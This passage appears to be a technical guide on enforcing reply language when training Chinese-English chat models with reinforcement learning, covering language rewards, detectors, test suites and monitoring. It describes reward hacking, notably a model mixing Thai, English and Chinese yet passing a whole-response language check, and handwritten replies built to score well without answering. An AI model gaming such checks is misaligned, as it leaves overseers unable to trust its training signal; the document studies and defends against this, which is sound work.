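| Score of the mixed reply | Mixed reply | Worst clean reply | Best clean reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| −13 | −2.64 | +0.25 | +0.51 |
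| −1 | −2.30 | −0.46 | +1.12 |

The extra 12 points barely strengthen the training signal against mixing. But they shrink the difference in advantage between the best and worst clean replies from 1.58 to 0.26, and the worst clean reply now gets a positive advantage. If mixed replies are rare, this affects few groups and does little damage. Early in training, when mixing may be common, the policy would learn much less about what makes a good answer. Ichihara and colleagues also used a very large penalty in translation, and it worked well, although the right language was much simpler to define in their task than it is in chat.

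### What enforcing a language costs

Researchers disagree on whether making a model reason in the user's language lowers its accuracy. DeepSeek found a slight loss in coding, and Mistral AI reported no loss. According to Zhang, Liang and colleagues, *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) found that a language-consistency reward reduced drift but greatly lowered accuracy. They also report that Tam and colleagues (2025) found that models did worse when they had to reason in the language of the question, especially in languages with little training data.

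Differences between the languages probably explain much of the disagreement. A model that learned most of its maths in English can lose more performance by reasoning in Thai than by reasoning in Chinese. The drift in *Cross-lingual Collapse* was minimal for Chinese, so preventing it there may reduce performance less. The DeepSeek comparison is more relevant to a Chinese-English model, but it is a single experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model, and coding got worse.

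M-Thinker's results suggest that a strict language rule and high accuracy can go together, but the training also included fine-tuning on correct solutions and a reward for matching the model's English reasoning. Either could offset a loss from the language rule. The paper's main measure also counts an answer as correct only if the whole response is in the right language. The small starting model could score at most 0.7% in Japanese on this measure, however good its maths was, so much of the improvement could come from consistency alone. Accuracy that ignores language, which the researchers also measured, is a better test of how much the rule reduces accuracy.

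Some researchers see a benefit in letting a model use several languages. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) had the policy write reasoning in multiple languages during training. On MGSM, a set of school maths problems in several languages, this raised average accuracy by 6.6% over GSPO, a variant of GRPO that scores and updates whole sequences. But GSPO had done worse than ordinary GRPO, and the gain over GRPO was only 1.3%. The benefit also comes from comparing different solutions to a problem, so the result is weak evidence that mixing Chinese and English within one solution helps.

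All of this concerns reasoning. A chat model can reason in English and then reply in Chinese, and a check on the reply alone still allows this. Such a check should reduce performance less than one on the reasoning, because the model only has to express a finished answer in Chinese, but there may still be some loss. After 2,000 words of English reasoning, a model could write a less natural Chinese reply. Users who read the reasoning may also want it in Chinese.

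A team can measure how much a language check reduces correctness by comparing otherwise identical runs with no check, a check on the final reply, and a check on both the reply and the reasoning. Bilingual graders should judge whether each answer is correct regardless of its language. If they counted every English answer as wrong, the check would appear to improve correctness just by reducing the number of English answers.

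### What developers have published for chat

Developers' reports rarely describe a language reward designed for ordinary Chinese-English chat. DeepSeek applied its reward to general prompts, but the published formula covers only the reasoning. The penalty that *Nemotron-Cascade* applies to responses to English prompts comes closest, since it is part of RLHF with a chat reward model and covers both the reasoning and the final reply.

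In an English reply to an English question, a Chinese character is nearly always a fault, so a simple search for non-English text is adequate. The reverse rule would not work for Chinese prompts, because Latin letters are often correct in a Chinese reply. The Chinese half of the check needs the list of accepted terms and the stored language for each prompt, and it will make more mistakes than the English half. If the team responds by checking only English prompts, or by using a much weaker penalty for Chinese ones, the policy may shift toward English, because wrongly using English would be penalized less than wrongly using Chinese.

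An instruction in the system prompt is simpler than any of these rewards and is worth trying first. Its effect depends on whether the policy trains with it. Zhang, Liang and colleagues added language instructions to their small model's prompts without further training, and its consistency on Chinese questions rose only from 63.0% to 65.2%. *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* kept an instruction in place throughout training, and the model stopped answering in Chinese. The retrained model's average word overlap with the reference answers was 0.203, close to the earlier model's 0.214 on the answers it gave in English. The paper attributes the difference to easier questions among those the earlier model answered in English.

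The instruction for a Chinese-English service would have to tell the model to reply in the language the user requests, rather than name one fixed language. The training prompts would also have to include enough requests for replies in the other language for the model to learn to do this.

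## How policies satisfy a language check without answering in the language

A language check is part of the reward, so training pushes the policy towards whatever the check measures, which may be less than the team wanted. In a simple case from *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a language model has to replace six digits with six pairs of digits, but the program that gives the reward looks only at the last pair. An answer that gets only that pair right gets the same reward as a fully correct one, so training doesn't favour the correct answer. A program that puts a single language label on a long reply leaves a similar gap, because the label describes only the main language.

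### A mixed answer that passed as Thai

*Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* reports on training Qwen3 base models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to reason about maths in French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai. One comparison run reproduced M-Thinker's reward, including its langdetect check and the judge that rewards similarity to English reasoning.

In one Thai question, the model had to find the probability that 1/n is a terminating decimal for a random odd number n below 2010. It correctly answered 1/201, but its reasoning kept switching between Thai, English and Chinese, often within a sentence. langdetect still labelled the response as Thai with a probability of 0.9999995.

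That figure is the program's confidence in the label, not the share of the text that is Thai. Suppose a detector combines 100 clues, such as short strings of letters, and each clue doubles the odds of the language it comes from. With 60 Thai clues and 40 English ones, the odds of Thai over English are 2²⁰ to 1, or about a million to one, so requiring a higher confidence would hardly have helped.

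According to the researchers, the policy used its stronger English and Chinese reasoning to score well with the judge, and added enough Thai to pass the check. This is plausible because a run with a similar label and no judge mostly stayed in the right language. But one response can't show how the policy came to mix languages. It may have done so from the start, and the reward may have failed to discourage it.

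### Labelling each line instead

The method that the paper proposes, progressive code-switching, labels every line separately:

line share = lines in the required language / lines in any natural language

The program first removes mathematical content and ignores lines with no other text. A wrong answer earns 0.1, a correct one earns 1, and a correct one whose line share reaches a threshold earns 1.1. Bad formatting or heavy repetition reduces the reward to 0. The threshold starts at 10%. Every 40 training steps, it rises by 10 percentage points if at least 90% of the correct answers reach it, up to a limit of 95%. Once nearly every answer passes, the bonus no longer distinguishes between them, so a higher threshold restores the training signal.

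These are averages over the five languages on MMATH, a set of maths problems, in percent:

| Model | Training | Correct | Line share | Correct, with a line share of at least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Bonus for a whole-response label | 26.8 | 93.3 | 20.2 |
| 4B | M-Thinker reproduction | 35.2 | 86.4 | 23.4 |
| 4B | Progressive code-switching | 33.0 | 97.5 | 32.3 |
| 8B | Bonus for a whole-response label | 31.8 | 98.2 | 30.2 |
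| 8B | M-Thinker reproduction | 38.8 | 93.6 | 34.0 |
| 8B | Progressive code-switching | 38.3 | 97.6 | 37.1 |

With the 4B model, a third of the M-Thinker run's correct answers fell below the 90% threshold, compared with 2% for progressive code-switching. With the 8B model, the figures were 12% and 3%. The 8B comparison depends heavily on the threshold. At 80%, the M-Thinker run scored slightly higher than progressive code-switching (38.2 to 37.9), but at 95% it scored much lower (22.9 to 34.3).

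The comparison doesn't prove that labelling lines prevents gaming. Progressive code-switching had no judge rewarding English-style reasoning, started from different fine-tuning data, and was trained on its main evaluation measure. A cleaner test would keep M-Thinker's reward and replace only the language check. The progressive code-switching paper reports that its method had the highest line share on every benchmark, but in its results for the 8B model on MMATH, the simple bonus was slightly ahead.

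Labelling each line by language also leaves gaps. A reply with nine short Chinese lines and one long English paragraph has a Chinese line share of 90%. The researchers looked for this and found that their method's longest lines were longer than those of the other runs in four of the five languages, but DeepSeek-V3 found mixed languages in only 0.7% to 1.6% of those lines. For chat, weighting each line by its length would close this gap. Stray English within a Chinese line would still pass, so the separate word count is needed to catch it.

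### How a correct Chinese reply fails a crude check

A stricter count can reject good replies. Suppose a user asks 去年销售额是a，今年是b，增长率怎么算？ ("Last year's sales were a and this year's were b. How do I calculate the growth rate?"). A good reply could have these two lines and a short program:

增长率的公式是r=(b-a)/a。
你可以在Excel里算，也可以在Jupyter里运行：

```
last_year = 80
this_year = 100
growth = (this_year - last_year) / last_year
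print(growth)
```

The Chinese text means "The formula for the growth rate is r=(b-a)/a. You can calculate it in Excel, or run this in Jupyter." The table shows the Chinese share by three measures. The counts exclude digits and punctuation, and treat a name such as "last_year" as one word and each letter in the formula as a word. The line count assumes that the detector labels code as English.

| Text counted | Characters | Words | Lines |
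|---|---|---|---|
| Whole reply | 20 of 93, or 22% | 14 of 28, or 50% | 2 of 6, or 33% |
| Without the code | 20 of 36, or 56% | 14 of 20, or 70% | 2 of 2, or 100% |
| Without the code and formula | 20 of 32, or 63% | 14 of 16, or 88% | 2 of 2, or 100% |
| Without the code, formula and product names | 20 of 20, or 100% | 14 of 14, or 100% | 2 of 2, or 100% |

At a 90% threshold, the reply fails the character and word counts until the program removes all three kinds of text. As in the SUMIF example, a policy trained on either count could learn to leave out the code or the product names.

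Removing code before the check can let an English reply pass as Chinese. If a reply says 请看： ("See below:") and puts an English explanation inside a code block, the remaining text is 100% Chinese. The program therefore has to check whether each code block contains code or prose, and also check long English comments within code.

### Short replies, names and shared characters

A two-character reply such as 可以 ("Yes, you can") gives a classifier little text to work with, but the script alone is enough to tell Chinese from English. A reply such as "42" has no language to check. A bonus for the right language and a penalty for the wrong one are equivalent except when the program can't decide. An undecided reply scores the same as a wrong-language reply under the bonus but the same as a correct one under the penalty, so a penalty lets the policy gain by writing replies that the program can't classify.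 The team should therefore allow "undecided" only for prompts that call for a number, a link or code.

An English name can have more characters than the Chinese around it. In 麻省理工学院（Massachusetts Institute of Technology）, only 6 of the 40 characters are Chinese, although giving both names may help the user. No list of accepted terms can include every name, so the program could also allow short English text in brackets after a Chinese name. The exception needs a length limit, or whole English sentences in brackets could also pass.

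Traditional and simplified Chinese are two ways of writing the same language, but some language identifiers label them separately. If the check requires identical labels, a good answer in traditional characters fails when the question was in simplified ones. The check should treat both labels as Chinese. Users care which script they get, so a team can check that separately, but short texts such as 一般不用 ("usually not") are identical in both.

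Japanese shares many characters with Chinese. In 東京大学は日本の大学です ("The University of Tokyo is a Japanese university"), a count by Unicode range would label 8 of the 12 characters as Chinese. The other four are kana, Japanese phonetic characters that a program can use to recognise the language. A few words without kana, such as 計算 ("calculate"), could be either Japanese or traditional Chinese. Accepting them as Chinese is reasonable for a Chinese prompt.

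### How often identifiers make mistakes

Most language identifiers do badly when a sentence contains two languages. *DIVERS-Bench* (Ojo, Kamel and Adelani, 2025) tested five of them on 5,940 sentences that mix Chinese and English. OpenLID named both languages in 0.38% of the sentences, and the other four, including langdetect, never did. They nearly always named one of the two. Four of the five chose English more often than any other label. The paper doesn't give the proportion of each language in the sentences, so English may have been the correct main language. But an identifier that rarely or never names both languages can't be relied on to detect stray English in a Chinese reply.

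Language detectors also do worse on informal text. The F1 score, which counts both missed cases and false alarms, for langdetect was 99.7% on professionally translated sentences in languages it supports and 75.7% on tweets. For fastText, the scores were 93.3% and 71.1%. The tweets covered fewer languages, so writing style doesn't explain the whole drop. There is no separate score for Chinese.

Identifiers that label each word do much better on mixed text. Hong, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *MixLID*, compared their own identifier with three others. These are the accuracies on words and similar units in Chinese-English text, in percent:

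| Identifier | ACS corpus | CodeMixBench |
|---|---|---|
| MaskLID | 37.5 | 61.6 |
| CLD3 | 86.2 | 80.5 |
| Polyglot Tagger | 94.7 | 83.9 |
| MixLID | 97.0 | 95.5 |

MixLID was trained partly on the ACS corpus, so CodeMixBench is a better test of how it performs on new text. Accuracy can also be high when a detector does poorly on the less common language. CLD3 has 80.5% accuracy on CodeMixBench, but its average F1 per language is only 46.0%.

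Even with 95.5% accuracy, word-level language labeling would mislabel about nine words in a 200-word mixed reply, so a rule that rejects a reply for one word labeled English would reject many good replies. Checking the script instead avoids most of these mistakes for Chinese and English, but it can't distinguish an accepted English term from an unnecessary one.

A language model can serve as a second detector. *CS-YODAS* (2026), a paper on a dataset of mixed-language speech, includes a prompt for going through a text word by word, with a Chinese sentence containing "often" and "also" as the example. This would be slow to run on every reply in training but practical for a sample. A team would need to test the prompt too, and neither of the identifier studies measures errors on short Chinese chat replies.

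### Testing the reward before training

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* describes an unusually careful test of a language reward. The researchers first fine-tuned a Qwen model to reason in the language of the question, either Greek or English, then used reinforcement learning to fix other faults. Before the reinforcement learning, they wrote 28 bad responses designed to score well and ran them through the scoring program. These included fluent Greek with no calculation, the same text at ten times the length, long lists of possible answers, and English hidden in a code block.

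The tests exposed three exploits in the researchers' draft reward. One was a fluent response with no calculation, which earned full marks. The researchers then required the reasoning to include an intermediate value that didn't just restate the answer. They did not set a minimum length because a policy could meet it with filler. Language rewards also required a minimum number of letters after the program had removed code and LaTeX, so a few Greek words around a block of English were not enough.

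In a pilot run, the reward program never received the instruction about which language to use, so the language part of the reward was always zero, and no error message appeared. Test responses couldn't have exposed this problem. The training program now won't start if the data has no such instructions, and it checks after the run that they reached the reward program. A Chinese-English team could similarly fail to pass along the expected language stored for each prompt.

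The researchers also found that their evaluation program misread some numbers. Greek writes 17,500 as 17.500, which the program read as 17.5. Of six answers with this separator, it marked five wrong although they were right. The reward used a corrected version of the program. A scorer for Chinese could similarly misread 1.5万, which means 15,000. It would then give English answers higher rewards even though it had no rule about language.

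The researchers compared four rewards on the same 2,000 prompts, one of them random. The results for Greek questions are in percent:

| Reward | Reasoning at least 90% Greek | Requested answer line missing | Obeyed a request to reason in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 97.98 | 24.1 | 44.8 |
| Random | 98.06 | 22.1 | 44.1 |
| Correctness, format and finishing within the limit | 98.22 | 2.5 | 48.8 |
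| The same, plus language | 98.02 | 5.6 | 45.9 |
| The same, plus language and obeying language requests | 98.27 | 2.8 | 53.9 |

The format reward clearly reduced missing answer lines, because the random reward left them almost unchanged. The language reward made no visible difference. The model already reasoned in Greek about 98% of the time and continued to do so without it. The experiment therefore can't show that the precautions kept the policy from gaming the language check. Testing that would take another run with the draft reward, starting from a model that often used the wrong language. Each reward also had only one training run.

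The 90% threshold is unsuitable for Chinese because counting characters overstates the share of English in a reply. A reply with 100 Chinese characters falls below 90% with just 12 Latin letters, the combined length of "Excel" and "Jupyter". The researchers also acknowledge that they counted all language mixing as a fault, although technical Greek often borrows English terms.

### A test list for Chinese-English chat

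A team can build a similar set of tests for its own check. These replies should pass:

| Test reply | If the check rejects it |
|---|---|
| The growth-rate answer with code, a formula and product names | Remove code and formulas before counting, and add the names to the accepted terms |
| 可以 as a complete answer | Use the script instead of a classifier for short text |
| A list of universities with English names in brackets | Allow short names in brackets |
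| An answer in traditional characters to a question in simplified ones | Treat both labels as Chinese |
| An English translation that the user requested | Correct the expected language stored with the prompt |
| Only code, when the user asked for only code | Skip the language check for that prompt |

These replies should fail:

| Test reply | If the check accepts it |
|---|---|
| A full English answer to the question about antibiotics | Stop and fix the classifier or the stored language before training |
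| A Chinese opening followed by a long English explanation | Weight lines by length |
| An English explanation in a code block | Check code blocks for prose, and require some Chinese text outside them |
| A Chinese answer that repeatedly uses "performance" for 性能 | Add or repair the word count, with its smaller penalty |
| A Japanese answer with many shared characters | Look for kana |

The full reward needs its own tests, because a reply can pass the language check and still deserve a low score. For example, the reply "感谢您的提问，这是一个很好的问题。" ("Thank you for your question. It is a very good question.") is entirely in Chinese but doesn't answer the question. It should score below a real answer that includes a few English terms. If it doesn't, the team should first see whether the language check wrongly flagged those terms, then look at the size of the penalty and the reward model's score for the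 empty reply.

Handwritten tests find particular faults but don't show how common they are. To measure that, a team needs bilingual readers to label a random sample of its policy's replies. If the check flags none of 300 good Chinese replies, the team can be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below about 1%. Replies about coding and office software need separate samples, since a low overall rate can hide frequent false alarms on those topics. The team should rerun the check on the handwritten tests and the samples whenever it changes the check, because a fix such as allowing names in brackets can also let English sentences through.

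## Monitoring training and repairing rare language mixing before release

A reward model and a language check can pass every test before training and still let English through once the policy starts to change. A team therefore needs to record the same figures at every checkpoint:

- the wrong-language rate, separately for prompts that call for Chinese and for English
- the share of replies with stray words from the other language, split the same way
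- the average reward of Chinese and of English replies
- the English reward minus the Chinese reward within groups of replies to the same prompt that contain both languages

The two reward figures should use the reward model's score before any language penalty. If the reward model scores English replies 0.3 higher and the penalty subtracts 1, their total is 0.7 lower. A log of the totals would then show no problem, even though any English reply that the detector misses still gains 0.3.

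A model that reasons before it replies should have separate language-mixing rates for its reasoning and its replies. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that models mix languages in their reasoning but mostly keep the final answer in the input language. A combined rate would therefore mainly reflect the reasoning, which many chat users never read.

It also helps to log where the wrong language begins and which language it is. In *OLA* (2026), a study of prompts that mix Korean and English, the faulty replies to mainly English prompts mostly began in the wrong language and rarely switched to the right one. When the prompt was mainly Korean, the replies were usually in the right language, but words from unrelated languages such as Japanese or Russian slipped in. A check that looks only for Chinese and English would miss those words.

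### Which pattern points to the reward model

This invented log covers prompts that call for Chinese:

| Training step | Wrong-language replies | Average reward, Chinese | Average reward, English | English minus Chinese, same prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 1.1 | 0.6 | +0.3 |
| 200 | 0.6% | 1.2 | 0.7 | +0.3 |
| 400 | 1.2% | 1.3 | 0.8 | +0.3 |
| 600 | 2.4% | 1.4 | 0.9 | +0.3 |

English replies receive higher rewards than Chinese replies to the same prompt. The overall averages suggest the opposite because most of the English replies here answer hard coding questions, on which every reply scores low. The wrong-language rate is doubling every 200 steps, so it would reach nearly 10% by step 1,000.

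To find out why English replies get higher rewards, the team can translate them into Chinese and score the translations. This takes much less compute than the comparison runs that separate the causes, because it needs no training.

| Wrong-language rate | Gap on the same prompt | Gap after translation into Chinese | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Positive | About zero | The reward model prefers English |
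| Rising | Positive | Still positive | The policy writes better answers in English |
| Rising | About zero | About zero | Training has damaged the policy's language control, or changes from other prompts have spread |
| Flat | Positive | About zero | The reward model prefers English, but the policy rarely writes it yet |

The measured gap is noisy while English replies are rare. With eight replies per prompt and 0.5% of them in English, only about 20 of 500 groups contain both languages. If scores within a group have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of the gap is about 0.12, so the team should pool data from several training steps before acting on a gap of 0.3.

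Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, published a real log of this kind. They took checkpoints of a 1.5-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained with GRPO on maths, and tested them on English problems:

| Training step | Replies that mix languages | Average score, mixed | Average score, one language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 0.438 | 0.281 |
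| 400 | 65.6% | 0.524 | 0.386 |
| 600 | 57.8% | 0.662 | 0.407 |
| 800 | 73.4% | 0.681 | 0.441 |
| 1,200 | 85.9% | 0.555 | 0.611 |
| 1,800 | 100% | 0.688 | none left |

They conclude that mixed replies consistently scored higher and that GRPO therefore reinforced mixing. But in their own figures, mixed replies scored lower at step 1,200. This reversal may be chance, because the percentages and averages all fit samples of 64 replies, which would include only nine in a single language at that step. The relative scores in the paper also match a comparison with the average over all replies, not over replies to the same problem, so differences in difficulty could affect them. From step 1,800, there were no longer both kinds of reply to compare. A team can avoid this problem by scoring a fixed set of Chinese replies and their English translations at every checkpoint, whatever the policy writes.

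A fixed set is even more useful if the scorer is also being trained. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek replaced conventional reward models with a generative one, in which the policy network also judges replies against written rubrics, and that reinforcement learning trains its judging too. A growing gap could then come from a change in the judge. Scoring the fixed set with both the current judge and a frozen early copy would reveal that change.

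### How many replies to check

If 0.5% of replies mix languages, a sample of 200 contains one case on average but has a 37% chance (0.995²⁰⁰) of containing none. A 95% chance of seeing at least one case takes about 600 replies. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference when the rate rises from 0.5% to 1% between two checkpoints, you need about 4,700 replies from each.

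A reinforcement learning batch of 600 prompts with eight replies each produces 4,800 replies anyway, and running a detector over them takes little compute. However, replies to the same prompt tend to share faults. If the correlation between them is 0.3, eight replies to one prompt carry as much information as 2.6 replies to different prompts, so the batch is equivalent to only about 1,550 independent replies.

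The detector's errors matter more when language mixing is rare. Suppose it catches 90% of mixed replies and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. In 10,000 replies with a true rate of 0.5%, it flags 45 mixed replies and about 100 clean ones. The measured rate is then nearly three times the true one, so bilingual readers have to check the flagged replies before anyone reports a rate.

The team can find cases with much less reading by sampling the prompts most likely to cause mixing. Suppose 5% of prompts cause mixing 8% of the time, and the rest cause it 0.1% of the time. The overall rate is still about 0.5%, but 200 replies to the risky prompts contain 16 cases on average. To estimate how often users see mixing, the team has to weight the rate for each kind of prompt by that kind's share of real use, because the 8% applies only to the risky prompts.

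User complaints, training logs and hard questions are good sources of risky prompts. Both Li and colleagues and *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* found more mixing on harder problems. In Chinese maths answers, Li and colleagues also saw English technical terms, stock phrases such as "Final Answer", and complete switches to English when the model was stuck.

### What developers have disclosed

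Zhipu AI used targeted prompts to repair faults as well as measure them. *GLM-4.5* (2025), its report on an earlier generation of models, describes "Pathology RL", a part of the last post-training stage that dealt with language mixing, excessive repetition and formatting mistakes. According to the report, penalising these faults during general training worked but was inefficient, because they often appeared in less than 1% of outputs. The developers therefore collected prompts that were very likely to trigger the faults and applied the penalties when training on those prompts.

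This choice suits GRPO, because a penalty works only in groups that contain both mixed and clean replies. With eight replies per prompt and a mixing rate of 0.5%, about 4% of groups contain a mixed reply. On prompts with a 20% mixing rate, 83% of groups do. The report says that the training lowered the remaining error rates but gives no figures from before or after.

*GLM-5* (2026) lists "language disfluencies" among the errors that general reinforcement learning should reduce, but does not mention language mixing. The reward combines fixed rules, trained reward models and generative reward models. The report describes the trained models as more open to reward hacking and the generative ones as noisier, which is a good reason to use a rule for the script check.

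DeepSeek had to repair language mixing after release. It launched V3.1 in August 2025 and a month later announced an update, V3.1-Terminus, with "fewer CN/EN mix-ups & no more random chars" (DeepSeek, 2025). In the Chinese announcement, DeepSeek says only that the update eased (缓解) both problems, which users had reported. None of the announcements gives a rate for either problem or describes the method.

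The model card for Terminus gives benchmark scores from before and after the update. DeepSeek reports that the score on BrowseComp-zh, a test of web research in Chinese, fell from 49.2 to 45.0, while the score on the English version rose from 30.0 to 38.5. The update also changed the search agent's template and tools, so these scores can't show whether the language repair did any harm.

DeepSeek's *更新日志* (change log) runs to August 2026 but mentions language mixing only in that September 2025 entry. The V4 model card (DeepSeek, 2026) covers architecture, licensing and data, but not faults in the output. These omissions are weak evidence that the mixing has stopped.

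### What outside researchers have measured

Li and colleagues measured mixing in Qwen and DeepSeek models on 500 maths problems. These are their results for Chinese prompts:

| Model | Last main training | Problems with a language switch | Tokens in the other language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Pretraining | 14.8% | 1.42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Fine-tuning and RLHF | 8.8% | 0.23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Rewards for correct answers | 77.4% | 4.28% |
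| QwQ-32B | Rewards for correct answers | 29.2% | 0.48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Fine-tuning and RLHF | 8.4% | 0.08% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Rewards for correct answers | 10.9% | 0.82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | The same, plus a language reward | 27.1% | 0.38% |

On English prompts, none of these models switched languages on more than 0.6% of problems, so a team that monitored only those prompts would have seen almost no switching.

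R1 switched languages on more problems than R1-Zero, despite its language reward. Li and colleagues suggest that their use of greedy decoding (a temperature of 0) may explain this. Another possible explanation is that the reward measured the share of words in the target language, rather than the number of problems with a switch. R1 did better on that share, writing less than half as much of its text in the other language as R1-Zero did (last column). The two measures can move in opposite directions, so a team should record both.

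These rates are too high to use as estimates for ordinary chat. They include the reasoning, and the detector counts many English terms that Chinese readers would accept, such as the name "Cauchy". The models also date from 2024 and early 2025.

*Recognized but Not Produced* (2026) tested models, including some from 2026, by asking for culturally specific kinship terms in Hindi, Korean and Tamil. In one group of tasks, all 128 failed answers from Zhipu's GLM-5.1 contained the requested script, but 47 of the 68 failed Hindi answers from Moonshot's Kimi-K2.6 did not. Mixing scripts or choosing the wrong one is thus still a problem in some languages. The figures cover only failed answers to an unusual task, and they don't include Chinese.

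### Comparing the repairs

| Repair | Main cost | Main side effect | Removes a bias in the reward model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted reinforcement learning | Finding trigger prompts and building an accurate check | The policy may avoid acceptable English terms | No |
| Fine-tuning on clean replies | Writing or correcting the replies | Style or skills may change | No |
| Check at output time | Extra computing and delay on every reply | False alarms; blocked terms | No |
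| Retraining the reward model | New preference pairs and another reinforcement learning run | Other behaviour may change and needs retesting | Yes |

Targeted training suits a fault that occurs less than 1% of the time when the reward model has passed its tests. As with the preference pairs, some prompts should call for English terms or a full English reply. This training should come late, because later training can bring the mixing back.

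Fine-tuning is simpler, but it also needs prompts that trigger language mixing. If 99.5% of replies are already clean, training on a random sample of clean ones changes very little. Training on the policy's own replies with the stray words corrected keeps the rest of the style intact.

The final training stage in *GLM-5* suggests a related method, although its developers used it to recover skills lost during training, not to remove mixing. The policy writes replies, and an earlier checkpoint acts as a teacher. The training signal for each token is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the policy's. If the policy gives "performance" a 2% probability at some point in a Chinese sentence and the teacher gives it 0.05%, the signal for that word is −3.7. This works only if the teacher rarely mixes languages. *DeepSeek-V4* describes merging more than ten specialist models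 in a similar way, so a team that does this should also measure each teacher's mixing rate.

An output-time check can start protecting users the same day. The service runs a detector on each reply and regenerates any that fail. With the detector above, it would regenerate about 1.5% of replies, most of them needlessly. Retries work less well on trigger prompts. If 20% of replies to a prompt are mixed, 4% are still mixed after one retry and 0.8% after two. Since the service can't take back text the user has already seen, it should at least check the first sentence before showing it, which catches replies that are in English from the start.

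Blocking English tokens altogether is riskier. When Li and colleagues blocked them in QwQ-32B-Preview on Chinese prompts, except for mathematical notation, accuracy fell by 5.6 points on the 500 problems but improved on 118 problems from the Chinese college entrance exam. They acknowledge that the constraint may disrupt the model, so the drop doesn't prove that mixing languages helps it reason. For chat, a team should apply such a block only to the final reply and exempt accepted English terms.

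They also trained a small network to decide which language switches to block and which to force. It raised accuracy on the exam problems by 2.92 points, but each test split had only about 24 problems, so the gain is less than one problem per split. About two-thirds of its interventions on these problems promoted English, so the network is unsuitable for removing language mixing.

Retraining the reward model is the slowest repair and makes sense only if the translated replies show that it gives English higher scores. In that case, the other repairs correct the language mixing but leave its cause in place for the next training run.

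### If Chinese users are already receiving English

1. Read a sample of the reported conversations and check the system prompt. A new instruction to answer in English may be the whole explanation.
2. Turn on the output-time check, or return to the last released model that didn't have the fault.
3. Run the affected prompts on saved checkpoints to find when the English began. If it began before reinforcement learning, look at the fine-tuning data.
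4. If it began during reinforcement learning, score the English replies and their Chinese translations with the reward model. If the English versions score higher, repair the reward model and train again from a checkpoint before the drift.
5. If they don't, find out whether the policy's Chinese answers are worse or its language control has weakened, and train the policy on the prompts that cause the problem.
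6. Before release, measure again on new prompts, including English questions, requests for translation and topics that need English terms.
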